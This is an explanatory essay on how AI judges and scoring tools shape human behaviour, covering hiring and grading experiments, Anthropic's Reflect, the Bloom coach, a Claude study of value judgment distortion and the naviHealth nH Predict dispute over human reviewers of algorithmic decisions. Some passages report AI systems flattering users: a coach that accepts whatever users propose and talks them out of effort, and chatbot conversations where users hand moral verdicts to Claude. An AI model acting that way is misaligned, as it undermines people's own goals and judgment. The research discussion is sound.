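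These results are good evidence that people respond to what they think the judge wants, not just to its being a machine. However, in the first experiment, 196 people quit in the group that had to do the writing exercise, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups, so those who stayed may have been unusually cooperative. The instructions also hinted fairly openly at what the researchers had in mind.

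If beliefs drive the effect, people with other beliefs should change their behavior in other ways, and some do. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) collects accounts of AI job interviews from Reddit and from interviews with applicants. Forty-one Reddit users and nine interviewees described using particular keywords. A smaller number exaggerated their energy or forced a smile because they assumed the system tracked their expressions. Bahala, a call-center agent in the Philippines whose account appears on Scroll.in, said an AI program scores him on his tone, positive language and the mood of each call. He nudges customers toward high-scoring words such as "perfect" and "great". He is trying to make the calls sound warm, unlike Goergen's participants, who chose an analytical style.

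Applicants' guesses about what an AI rewards can easily be wrong. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial interview tool that scores only the transcript, so smiling doesn't raise an applicant's score. Reward hacking in AI training is different because the system receives the actual reward and learns from it. A job applicant may hear nothing back except a rejection, so she can spend years trying to meet criteria that the tool doesn't use.

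### Writing captions for ChatGPT

Whereas Goergen and colleagues mostly measured how people described themselves, *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) measured the work people produced. In November 2024, the researchers paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They told half the participants that ChatGPT would grade their captions and the other half that a graduate student would. Both groups saw the same criteria: captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its picture earned a $1 bonus.

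Afterwards, ChatGPT (using the model GPT-4o) and three graduate students each graded every caption, whichever grader the writer had expected.

| Average per caption | Writer expected a human | Writer expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Writing time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Score from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
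| Score from human graders, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People wrote longer captions for ChatGPT but spent less time on them. ChatGPT preferred the captions written for a human, while the human graders slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT. One reason is that the human graders rewarded length more. An extra 100 characters raised their scores by about one point, compared with half a point from ChatGPT.

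When Almog and colleagues controlled for length, both kinds of grader gave lower scores to the captions written for ChatGPT, by 12.1 to 20.5 percent of a standard deviation depending on the measure of quality. That gap is fairly small, and the comparison is questionable because the AI judge led people to write longer captions, which the human graders liked. Controlling for length therefore removes one way the AI judge may have improved the work. An employer might be happy with the longer captions if they want full descriptions, but probably not if they want concise ones.

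The extra length could be effort diversion, if people thought ChatGPT would reward quantity and so wrote more but took less care over each sentence. Almog and colleagues suspect that participants expected human graders to prefer short, polished captions, in which case the participants misjudged the human graders too.

The rise in pasting is more striking. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign that someone took text from an outside tool such as ChatGPT, and it was 9.7 percentage points more common when ChatGPT was the judge. The difference in writing time disappears once they account for pasting. But 26 people, who each pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, produced roughly three quarters of all the captions with pasted text, so the gap could depend heavily on how a few people happened to be split between the two groups. Pasting doesn't prove AI use, although half of those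 26 people predicted, for a $1 bonus, that detection software would flag their writing as AI-generated.

A student in eSchool News (2025) gives one possible motive: "If you can use AI to grade me, I can use AI to write." People may also paste in more AI-written text because they expect a human reader, but not ChatGPT, to dislike it.

Employers have a reason to accept some of these side effects, because AI grading is cheaper. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day of work on the program that ran it. The three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

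### Why the bonus depended on rank

Almog and colleagues designed the bonus to rule out the possibility that people took less care over their captions because they expected ChatGPT to grade generously. Captions competed only with others that had the same kind of grader, so if ChatGPT added two points to everyone's score, the same captions would still win. If every caption with a score of at least 7 had earned a dollar instead, a writer who expected generous grades could have submitted something mediocre and still hoped to be paid.

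Even when pay depends on rank, some beliefs about the grader can affect how hard writers try. A writer might think that ChatGPT grades erratically or can't tell a good caption from an average one. Either belief makes winning seem more like chance and weakens the incentive to polish a caption.

### Missing a human audience

People may also care less about impressing a machine. After the caption task, Almog and colleagues asked participants how happy a high score from their grader made them, apart from the money. The average was 4.41 out of 5 for a human grader and 4.09 for ChatGPT. This fits the idea that people value praise from a person for its own sake, but the survey can't show that taking less pleasure in ChatGPT's scores caused the weaker captions.

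In *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026), a study of graded programming projects, many students preferred a human grader, partly because they felt the AI overlooked their effort and improvement. A student who believes this has one less reason to put in effort that doesn't show in the finished code. However, the study asked about students' opinions, not how hard they worked.

Resentment could also matter. Jason Thatcher, who co-wrote a study of bots that evaluate workers, says that people feel uncomfortable when software has the authority to approve or reject their work. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) reports that the study found workers push back. As Nagin's call-center experiment suggests, people who feel badly treated may be more willing to cheat, even if they have no theory about what the AI rewards.

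### When nobody knows the criteria

Uncertainty about the rules is a larger problem in workplaces than in the caption experiment, where everyone saw three criteria on the screen. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed workers in British telecom and finance call centers. Of the respondents, 81.3 percent face constant voice recording, typically with software that rates the emotion in a call. Workers described scores that dropped without explanation and feared losing points for their tone or accent. Union representatives said the scores can change variable pay by up to 40 percent.

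A worker who can't see the rules might give up on the score and focus on helping the caller. With that much pay at stake, she might instead try to satisfy everything she thinks the system could be measuring, and sound cheerful even to someone calling about a death in the family. Human managers can have obscure standards too, but a worker can usually ask them what went wrong. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct mistakes and workers could challenge their scores.

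Uncertainty and beliefs about what the AI scores highly are hard to separate, because people rely more on their assumptions when they have less information. Goergen and colleagues deliberately withheld details about the assessor. Telling people clearly what the AI scores highly might therefore shrink the effect they found, but it would also let people know what to fake.

### Mixed results in hiring and feedback

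Larger studies of real applicants and workers have had mixed results. Avery and colleagues invited 2,535 applicants for technology jobs to record interview answers, and told about half of them that an AI would assess the answers. Completion was 3 percentage points lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Both an AI and professional recruiters then scored the completed interviews. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role a year later, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' score.

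This result counts against the idea that trying to please an AI makes its scores useless. But the AI score explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new position, and many of these applicants had expected a human to judge them. Comparing graders also doesn't show whether applicants answered differently for an AI.

An AI judge may have a greater effect on who applies. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants wrote a job application and then decided whether to submit it under different kinds of evaluation. Compared with human evaluation, evaluation by ChatGPT alone reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Applications also fell when humans and ChatGPT evaluated together. People who disliked competition accounted for most of the drop. Women in this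 group received the best evaluations from ChatGPT but applied least often. An employer who compared applicants before and after introducing an AI judge might therefore see a change even if no individual applicant had behaved differently.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, so applicants who talked to the AI were still judged by people. Those applicants were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that AI "changes how information is expressed in the interview" and that this information predicts how well people suit the job. The presence of a machine doesn't seem, by itself, to make people behave worse.

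AI feedback can also help people do better work. In an experiment at a US software company, support agents who chose to consult frequent AI feedback improved on a performance measure (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study*). Adding a comparison with colleagues reduced the gain, which fits Shopify's decision to stop presenting AI use as a contest. However, agents who choose to read feedback may be keener to improve than those who don't, and a higher performance measure doesn't guarantee happier customers.

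*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) reviews an experiment in which students who used an AI grader wrote mathematical proofs that scored 11 percent better than those of students without one, though only about half said they were satisfied with the grader. Another study it reviews found that students learned less when an automatic grader wrongly marked answers as correct, because they were less likely to suspect a mistake. People seem to question an AI's judgment less when it is favorable, and this may matter more than any attempt to cheat when the score is about oneself.

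### Does the change outlast the judge?

Most of the people in these experiments probably adapted to the judge without changing what they cared about. Goergen and colleagues invited the participants in their baseline study back at least four days later and randomly assigned them a judge again. People who switched from a human to an AI described themselves as more analytical, and those who switched the other way described themselves as less so. If the AI had changed people's idea of a good candidate, those who switched to a human should have kept more of the analytical style.

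Some of this may not have been gaming, since most people are analytical in some situations and intuitive in others, and can honestly stress whichever side seems relevant. The studies relied on self-descriptions, so they don't show whether anyone would think more analytically at work.

One or two online sessions are also a poor test of goal replacement. The participants wanted money or a place in a research pool, and had little reason to care about the judge afterwards. In the caption experiment, the bonuses depended on everyone's captions, so nobody could find out during the task which ones had won. Beliefs about AI may have changed since people wrote captions for GPT-4o in 2024, and the effect could change with them. Bahala, by contrast, gets a score from the software on call after call. He has time to learn what works, and perhaps to start hearing a call without a "perfect" in it as a bad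 one.

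## Do AI reflection tools change what people aim for?

A call-center worker scored by software needs good scores to protect his pay. AI reflection tools put less pressure on their users, who mostly choose to use them and don't have to show anyone the results. If one of these tools changes what its users aim for, it probably does so by changing how they see themselves.

### What the tools show people

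On July 9, 2026, Anthropic released a test version of Reflect, a feature that describes how a person has used its Claude chatbot. In *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), the company says it wanted to help people decide how often to use AI and which tasks to leave to a human.

Reflect lets a user look back over periods from a month to a year. It shows a short written summary, the user's most active day and peak hour, the total number of conversations, and a percentage for each main topic. The day, hour and total are simple counts. Claude works out the topics and writes the summary, so these parts are AI-generated self-metrics. Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, a help page for the feature, warns that both can be inaccurate.

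The most personal part covers four "AI fluency" skills. Delegation is deciding what to hand to the AI and what to keep. Description is giving the AI useful context and instructions. Discernment is judging what it produces. Diligence is taking responsibility for the work, including how one describes AI's part in it. Claude writes observations about these skills, for example that someone often reworks email drafts in their own voice, and pairs each observation with a practical next step. A written observation is less of a target than a score of 70 out of 100, but people can still learn from it what good AI use consists of and how they are doing at it.

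Reflect also displays open questions. One asks users to name something they want to keep doing themselves, "even if Claude could do it faster", and users can talk the answer through with Claude. Users can also set quiet hours and break reminders, and can dismiss both. Similar tools for phones have had modest effects. *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (Bhat, Shi et al., 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which timers and other self-control tools cut the time people spent on distracting technology by a small to medium amount. It also cites a study in which dashboards and pop-up reminders made people more aware of their screen time but no more in control of it.

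Google and WHOOP offer AI health coaches that discuss users' wearable data with them. These coaches start from measurements such as sleep and heart rate, whereas Reflect starts from conversations and skips any that use a health app. A WHOOP user may also see a new Recovery score every morning, but Claude writes a recap only when the user opens the Reflect page, so Reflect gives people far fewer chances to start working toward what it describes.

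### Why Reflect didn't count hours

At launch, Reflect did not show how long people had spent with Claude. In Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, said this was partly because Anthropic hadn't been tracking the figure internally, as it was something the product team "didn't want to maximize". This reasoning applies Goodhart's law to the company's own staff, who might have started trying to increase the figure if they had tracked it.

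Anthropic planned to add the usage-time figure later so people could use it alongside their time limits. The figure may help a user who wants to cut down, even though it is risky for a product team. But fewer hours is also a proxy, and someone who aims for it could give up an hour of useful tutoring as easily as an hour of idle chat.

Critics suspect that Reflect will increase use whatever its makers intend. TechCrunch argued that the feature is "quietly selling you on AI", according to The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much*. On this view, a list of everything Claude has done makes the chatbot seem indispensable. Reflect may also suggest setting up a Project, which saves the user from repeating background information but makes it harder to switch to a rival. Linthicum said the aim was to help people meet their goals more efficiently and "hopefully get off of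 Claude".

An Engadget journalist's experience fits both accounts. The journalist had been asking Claude to track down statements by technology executives, and Reflect recommended building a custom fact-checking skill. The resulting template made Claude list its sources and its confidence in each claim. The journalist found the template helpful and wouldn't have thought to ask for it. It tied the journalist more closely to Claude, but it also served an aim any reporter already has.

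Anthropic could compare how much people use Claude before and after they open Reflect, which would help settle the argument about use. It wouldn't show whether their goals had changed, because people can use Claude more while pursuing the same goals.

### How a summary could shift someone's aims

Suppose a history teacher plans lessons with Claude because she wants her pupils to enjoy the subject. Her recap can cover only what happened in her chats, not the pupils who looked bored in class or the lesson she planned on paper with a colleague. Some of what makes AI use good also happens outside the chats. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* defines 24 behaviors that make up safe and effective work with AI, and only 11 of them are directly observable in conversations with Claude. The other 13 include being honest about AI's role in a piece of work.

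The recap then presents some of the behavior it covers as skill. The teacher reads that she explains her lesson topics well but usually accepts Claude's first draft. The suggested next step is to ask for several versions and compare them. She does this for a month, then reads in the next recap that she now weighs alternatives before choosing. That is true, and she may well have become better at working with Claude, but neither recap covers whether her pupils enjoy history.

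Over a year, this could lead her to spend more time comparing drafts and less time talking to pupils, which would be effort diversion. Or it could lead her to judge her lesson planning by how skillfully she uses Claude, while sincerely saying that she cares about her pupils' enjoyment. Nguyen would call this application capture.

This sequence is hypothetical and could fail at any step. The teacher may never open Reflect again, or may find the advice useless. She also sees her pupils every day, so she has plenty of evidence that doesn't come from Claude. The risk seems greater for aims with little outside feedback, such as becoming more patient, where a fluent monthly summary might be the clearest sign of progress a person gets. In the experiment with false step counts, low numbers made people think worse of their activity but didn't make them walk more. A recap could affect behavior more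 strongly because it comes with instructions.

*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, also asks whether people who repeatedly reflect with AI are working toward a future they have considered and chosen, or one the system has made convincing. This is a question for future research. The review draws many of the risks it lists from the discussion sections of papers, where researchers often speculate beyond their results.

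One study in the review comes close to the teacher's case. Fitzsimons and colleagues studied American teenagers who used AI to write college application essays. These essays were less personally meaningful than the ones the students wrote alone, but the students thought they were of higher quality and became less confident in their own abilities. Writing such an essay can help a teenager work out what matters to her, and a polished text doesn't prove that she has. But applicants also want to get into college, and someone who prefers the polished essay for that reason hasn't necessarily changed her goals.

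### How a conversation could bring out other goals

AI could also have the opposite effect, because people can tell a chatbot things that no sensor records. A step counter can't detect that a man walks to see his neighbors, or that a woman exercises so she can lift her grandson. If people describe these reasons to an AI coach, it can base its plans on them, and describing them may remind people why they started.

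*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise app built on this idea. Its AI coach asks new users about their goals, past attempts and obstacles before it proposes a weekly plan. The coach follows motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out a client's own reasons for change instead of prescribing what to do. One participant said that the app's questions about her reasons kept her "constantly" thinking about them. Another had foot problems that ordinary workout programs couldn't accommodate, and she could adapt the plan to what her body could do.

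The reflective questions in these tools may matter more than the AI. Jörke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who answered reflective questions before setting a weekly exercise plan were more motivated and took more steps than people who received automatically personalized plans. Bhat and colleagues tested a simpler tool, WellScreen, with 25 students. Each day for two weeks, the students guessed how long they would use their phones, guessed again in the evening, and then looked up the true figure. Guessing first gives people something to compare the figure with, and the students said the exercise helped them recognize their habits. The study had no comparison group, however, so it's unclear how much of this came from the tool.

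It can also be hard to tell whether a chatbot has drawn out a goal the person already had or supplied a new one. If a coach asks a father whether he wants more energy for his children, he will probably say yes. The transcript and the resulting plan would look the same whether he had this goal all along or just agreed with a pleasant suggestion.

### An AI coach that changed attitudes more than activity

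The best experimental evidence on these tools comes from a trial of the Bloom app. In May and June 2025, Jörke and colleagues randomly assigned 54 Apple Watch owners, most of them fairly inactive, to one of two versions of the app for four weeks. Both versions had weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as people completed their plans. One group of 26 also had Beebo and AI-written messages and summaries. The other 28 had no AI but typed answers to the same reflective questions that Beebo asked.

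| Outcome | With the AI coach | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's current activity is good for one's health | +1.2 points | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with one's activity | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Finding exercise enjoyable | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Confidence in one's ability to exercise regularly | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Share getting 150 minutes of activity a week | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |

Both groups became much more active, with participants averaging 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study. They had volunteered and received at least $126, so ordinary users would probably gain less. The coach had no clear extra benefit. The group with Beebo added about 700 fewer steps a day than the other group, but its activity held up better from week to week, and chance could explain both differences.

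The groups differed more in how they talked about exercise. People without the coach mostly said they felt more motivated. People with it described enjoying exercise more, forgiving themselves for missed days and noticing activity they had never counted. One woman, who had believed she didn't do enough exercise, realized that digging holes in her garden was exercise. Her idea of being active grew to include something she already did, which is roughly the reverse of what happened to the Fitbit wearers who skipped the opera.

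Most of the evidence comes from these interviews. The survey shows almost no difference in enjoyment, and the researchers ran no significance tests on the survey answers because they had asked so many questions without firm predictions. The participants also knew they were talking to the people who had built the coach, which may have made them less critical of it.

The larger rise in satisfaction can be interpreted in more than one way, since the people who had the coach were no more active than the others. Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026) presents the change as a success, because people who believe that their activity does them good tend to keep moving. The four-week study was too short to check whether the participants did. Alternatively, a kind coach may make people content with less. One participant complained that the AI "kind of was talking me out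 of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan. Another said that it accepted whatever she proposed, which a good trainer would not do.

Bloom's garden is also a proxy, since it bloomed fully when a user completed 100 percent of the week's plan. A user could reach 100 percent by exercising more or by asking Beebo for an easier plan. People with the coach edited their plans more often than those without it (6.9 times a week versus 5.6) and completed slightly more of them (87 percent versus 83). Many of these edits were probably sensible, such as moving a walk because of rain. But completion rates alone don't show whether people adapted their plans or made them easier, so the step counts the researchers also had from the watches were useful.

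People with the coach spent 5.6 times as long in the app as people without it. If Reflect has a similar effect, its critics could be right that it increases use, even if its users also develop a healthier view of their habits.

### When the coach has its own idea of progress

Beebo's designers chose not to push people toward performance. Jörke told Stanford HAI that commercial apps often treat coaching as an optimization problem, in which a chatbot takes in data and prescribes a workout that the user is expected to follow. He is promoting a rival approach, but research on WHOOP Coach partly supports his criticism. According to the summary by Jörke and colleagues, Loerakker and colleagues found that users had mixed impressions of WHOOP Coach. The most common complaints were that its answers were generic and impersonal and that it focused too much on performance. Users got useful insights only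 when they gave the coach enough context about their lives.

These complaints show that the coach's standard for progress differed from what some users wanted. They also suggest that those users had kept their own goals, because a person who had fully adopted the coach's standard would have had little reason to object to it. The concern would be with satisfied users, whose goals may have changed to fit the coach. An interview about the product can't easily distinguish them from users whose goals the coach already suited.

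A different design could make performance less central. In *Designing KRIYA*, Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026) showed 18 college students a prototype AI companion for step and sleep data. Users choose a "Comfort Zone", a realistic range for the day, instead of a single target. In the evening they discuss with the AI why the day went as it did, and can explore how a small change, such as a short walk after class, might affect a future day. The students treated the data as something to interpret more than as a measure of performance. Reflection felt supportive or stressful depending on its emotional framing.

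This was a single session of about an hour with made-up step and sleep data, and it is easier to be curious about a bad night's sleep when it isn't your own. KRIYA also introduces new numbers, including a "Surprise Score" for how far the day departed from expectations and a probability of staying within a future Comfort Zone. After a few months with their own data, some students might start trying to keep the score low and the probability high.

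### Handing value judgments to an AI

People also ask general chatbots what they should care about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for several ways a conversation could leave people less able to think and act for themselves. In the most relevant of these, which they call value judgment distortion, someone's judgments about what is good or important stop reflecting their own values. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. After talking to Claude, they begin to weigh titles or pay above the creative fulfillment they actually value. This resembles value capture, but the influence comes from a chatbot instead of a ranking.

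The researchers couldn't observe anyone's real values in a chat, so they measured the potential for distortion, meaning how much a user left moral judgments and questions of value to Claude. At the lowest level, Claude helps users clarify what they think. In a moderate case, the user regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically relies on Claude's moral judgment and may say they trust no other guidance.

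Severe potential appeared in about one conversation in 2,100, moderate potential in about one in 210 and mild potential in about one in 70. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate would mean about 48,000 cases daily. These rates are approximate. Claude classified the conversations, and more than 95 percent of its labels fell within one level of a human's label. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a label of "moderate" counts as a match even when a person would have said "severe".

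Users almost always asked for these judgments and rarely pushed back. Most wanted a verdict on someone in their lives, their own behavior, or a relationship, and fewer asked about their own worth. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that asking for advice is not in itself a loss of values. People also defer to parents and doctors, and may have good reasons for it.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A company that trained its models on such ratings alone could therefore encourage the pattern. The few conversations with signs that someone's value judgments had actually been distorted received less approval than average. But the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, so low ratings are to be expected.

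In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no case of actual value judgment distortion. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they could detect a case only if the user expressed something like regret or resentment in the same conversation, and many people would realize their mistake later or never mention it to Claude. Goal replacement would be especially hard to find this way, because someone who has fully adopted a new value wouldn't regret it. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see anyone's priorities drift over several months.

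The study provides even less evidence about reflection tools in particular. Its data predate Reflect by seven months, and most of the value judgments concern other people and relationships rather than users' own habits or progress. It does show that some people readily let an AI tell them what matters. The teacher in the earlier example would have to do the same before her recap could change her aims.

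### Has anyone measured a change in goals?

None of these studies compared what people wanted before and after using an AI reflection tool. Bloom came closest, but its surveys covered beliefs, satisfaction, enjoyment and barriers to exercise, not whether people's reasons for exercising had changed or whether they would give up something they valued for a fuller garden.

It is still unknown whether these tools change what people aim for. Bloom makes it plausible that an AI coach can, within a month, influence how people think about a goal. The change there was mostly toward a broader and more forgiving idea of exercise. A coach focused only on performance might narrow people's goals instead, but the complaints about WHOOP Coach show that some users disliked that focus without showing that any adopted it.

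## How could this weaken the human judgment that AI oversight relies on?

When a step count changes how someone exercises, any harm falls mostly on that person. But employers also score some people whose job is AI oversight, which means checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. If someone who reviews an AI's decisions on insurance claims changes how she works to raise her score, she may let through mistakes that harm patients.

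### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an AI system recommends which claims to pay, and a reviewer can accept or override each recommendation. She needs her own standard, because she can't find the system's mistakes by comparing its decisions with what it usually decides. She also needs enough time to look at each case and the willingness to disagree with the system. She has to report her findings honestly, since managers and developers learn about errors from her reports.

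A score on the reviewer could damage each of these, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| What oversight needs | How a score could damage it | Observed or conjectured? |
|---|---|---|
| An independent standard | She starts to judge cases by whatever raises her score | Conjectured |
| Willingness to disagree | Disagreement lowers her score, so she overrides less | Observed, according to former staff of a US insurer that disputes their account |
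| Honest reports | She records whatever produces the right number | Observed among child-welfare workers, although the score was not about them |
| Time to look | The score rewards volume, so she spends less time on each case | Partly observed in software companies |

### A target based on an algorithm's predictions

The closest observed case is naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the US public insurance program for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a new patient will need to stay by comparing them with about 6 million earlier patients. Case managers, often therapists or nurses, follow patients and can press for more care. A naviHealth physician makes any decision to stop paying.

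Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents showing the target these case managers had to meet. In 2022, they had to keep nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 naviHealth narrowed this to less than 1 percent. A staff presentation showed how case managers had done against the target each month, so they saw their own work measured against a model's projections.

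The target applied to the total across a case manager's patients. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could use no more than 101. A case manager could give one patient extra days if others left early, but the margin was small. Ross and Herman describe one case manager with 27 patients. If the algorithm projected 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days and the 1 percent margin would be less than five days. Ross and Herman also mention a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days after the projected discharge, which is more than three times that margin.

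The 2023 figure included patients who left early because they went back to the hospital. If naviHealth simply added up the days, a patient who got worse and returned to the hospital after five days would have improved the case manager's number as much as one who recovered in the same time.

Three former case managers said that case managers could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late. The three also said that naviHealth turned down most of their requests for longer stays, and that case managers were sometimes afraid to ask.

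If these accounts are accurate, the target made staff less willing to disagree with the algorithm, but it doesn't seem to have replaced their own standards. The former case managers described having to choose between their job performance and their conscience, and they could only feel that conflict because they still knew what they thought was right. They might therefore have started disagreeing with the algorithm again soon after the target ended.

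The physicians were a second check, but not a fully independent one. Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023) reports that they took advice from case managers who had to meet the 1 percent target. If a case manager keeps quiet about doubts over a discharge, the physician may never learn of them. In 2021, before the targets in these documents, staff had complained that one physician kept overruling their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that physicians are trained to read all the documents.

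Following the algorithm's projections closely could also hide its mistakes. If payment stops on the projected date, most stays will end around then, and the projections will look accurate. The length-of-stay figures would not show that a patient needed ten more days, though records of appeals or hospital readmissions might. This is an inference from how the measure works, and Ross and Herman do not report that it happened.

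Some of the projections may have been better than the judgment they replaced. Nursing homes have long had a financial reason to keep patients longer than necessary. One former care coordinator supported the algorithm because it aimed to send people home sooner, and they have less risk of infection there. But the length of past stays also depended on what patients could afford and whether they had family to help them, so projections based on those stays may not reflect medical need. naviHealth had published no studies of how well the algorithm worked in practice.

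### UnitedHealth's denial and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said the 1 percent target was one of several performance measures, was based on company-wide data, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. When case managers missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons. So the company and its former staff agree that the target existed but disagree about how much it mattered.

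UnitedHealth Group states in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026) that care coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it. According to the company, only physicians deny care, and they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the nH Predict algorithm. Coordinators use the algorithm to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review coverage. Even on this account, the algorithm influences when a person looks at a case, although coordinators have the final say over the schedule.

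The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. These records could show how much pressure the target put on those staff. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth began using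 naviHealth's staff and its algorithm at the same time, so the increase doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed, and the 3 percent target came later.

The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In September 2026 UnitedHealth again denied the allegations and pointed out that the court has not certified the case as a class action (*Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026). Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. That date may slip, since the court asked both sides in September to propose later deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

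Many articles repeat the lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the other denials were wrong.

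### When a better score means more missed errors

naviHealth's target concerned days of care, not how often staff overrode a decision. An invented example with a target for agreement makes the danger easier to see. A reviewer checks 1,000 AI decisions, of which 50 are wrong. She catches 30 of these errors and misses 20. She also overrides 19 correct decisions by mistake. That is 49 overrides in all, so she agrees with the AI 95.1 percent of the time.

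Her employer then sets a target of 99 percent agreement, which allows her only 10 overrides. Even if every override corrects a real error, she misses 40 others. Her score improves, but she misses at least twice as many errors as before.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the AI | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct decisions overridden | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
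| Meets the target, every override right | 99% | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Meets the target, overrides as accurate as before | 99% | about 6 | about 44 | about 4 | about 48 |
| Has no target | 95.1% | 30 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Makes no mistakes | 95.0% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When reviewers are scored on how often they agree with the AI, one who approves everything without reading it scores higher than one who judges every case correctly. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer can meet an agreement target above 95 percent only by letting some of its errors through.

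In the best case, the target also stops the reviewer from overriding correct decisions, so 40 decisions end up wrong instead of 39 (last column). If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, she would have done almost no extra harm. But she would have to know which 10 of her 49 overrides were the soundest. If she can't tell, about 48 decisions end up wrong, almost as many as with no reviewer. The two kinds of mistake also often aren't equally bad. A patient who goes home too early may end up back in the hospital, whereas a patient who stays a few unnecessary days mainly costs the insurer money.

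An employer could have a sensible reason to watch the agreement rate. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time and a reviewer overrides a fifth of its decisions, most of those overrides must be mistakes, and a manager can go through some cases with the reviewer. But the manager can't tell from the rate whether a reviewer who agrees 99 percent of the time is skilled or has stopped looking. To find out, someone has to establish independently which decisions were wrong.

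### Caseworkers who change the inputs

People can also change the information they give a system so that its output matches their own judgment. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports on a two-year study of a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin, where a researcher observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff members. The agency's caseworkers filled in CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), a 104-item assessment designed to help with discussing a child's needs and planning care. An algorithm used the answers to recommend mental health services and a type of foster home, and to calculate how much the state would pay the foster parents.

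Because greater needs brought more money, caseworkers exaggerated children's problems. Some did it to keep a child in a stable home when they thought the standard payment was too low. Others faced pressure from foster parents who expected the rate they had received for their last child. Experienced staff taught newcomers how to raise the payment without attracting attention. A consultant described a child who became severely ill every year around the holidays. The assessment covered only the past 30 days, so staff edited the scores in advance.

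These caseworkers seem to have kept judging cases by their own standard and often disagreed with the algorithm. But they responded by changing its inputs, without openly recording an objection. This may well have helped the child, and the researchers regard much of it as "repair work" on a badly designed system. However, the agency's data stopped reflecting what children needed, and some children went to services they had no use for. If an auditor later tested the algorithm against those records, they would be treating the altered inputs as accurate.

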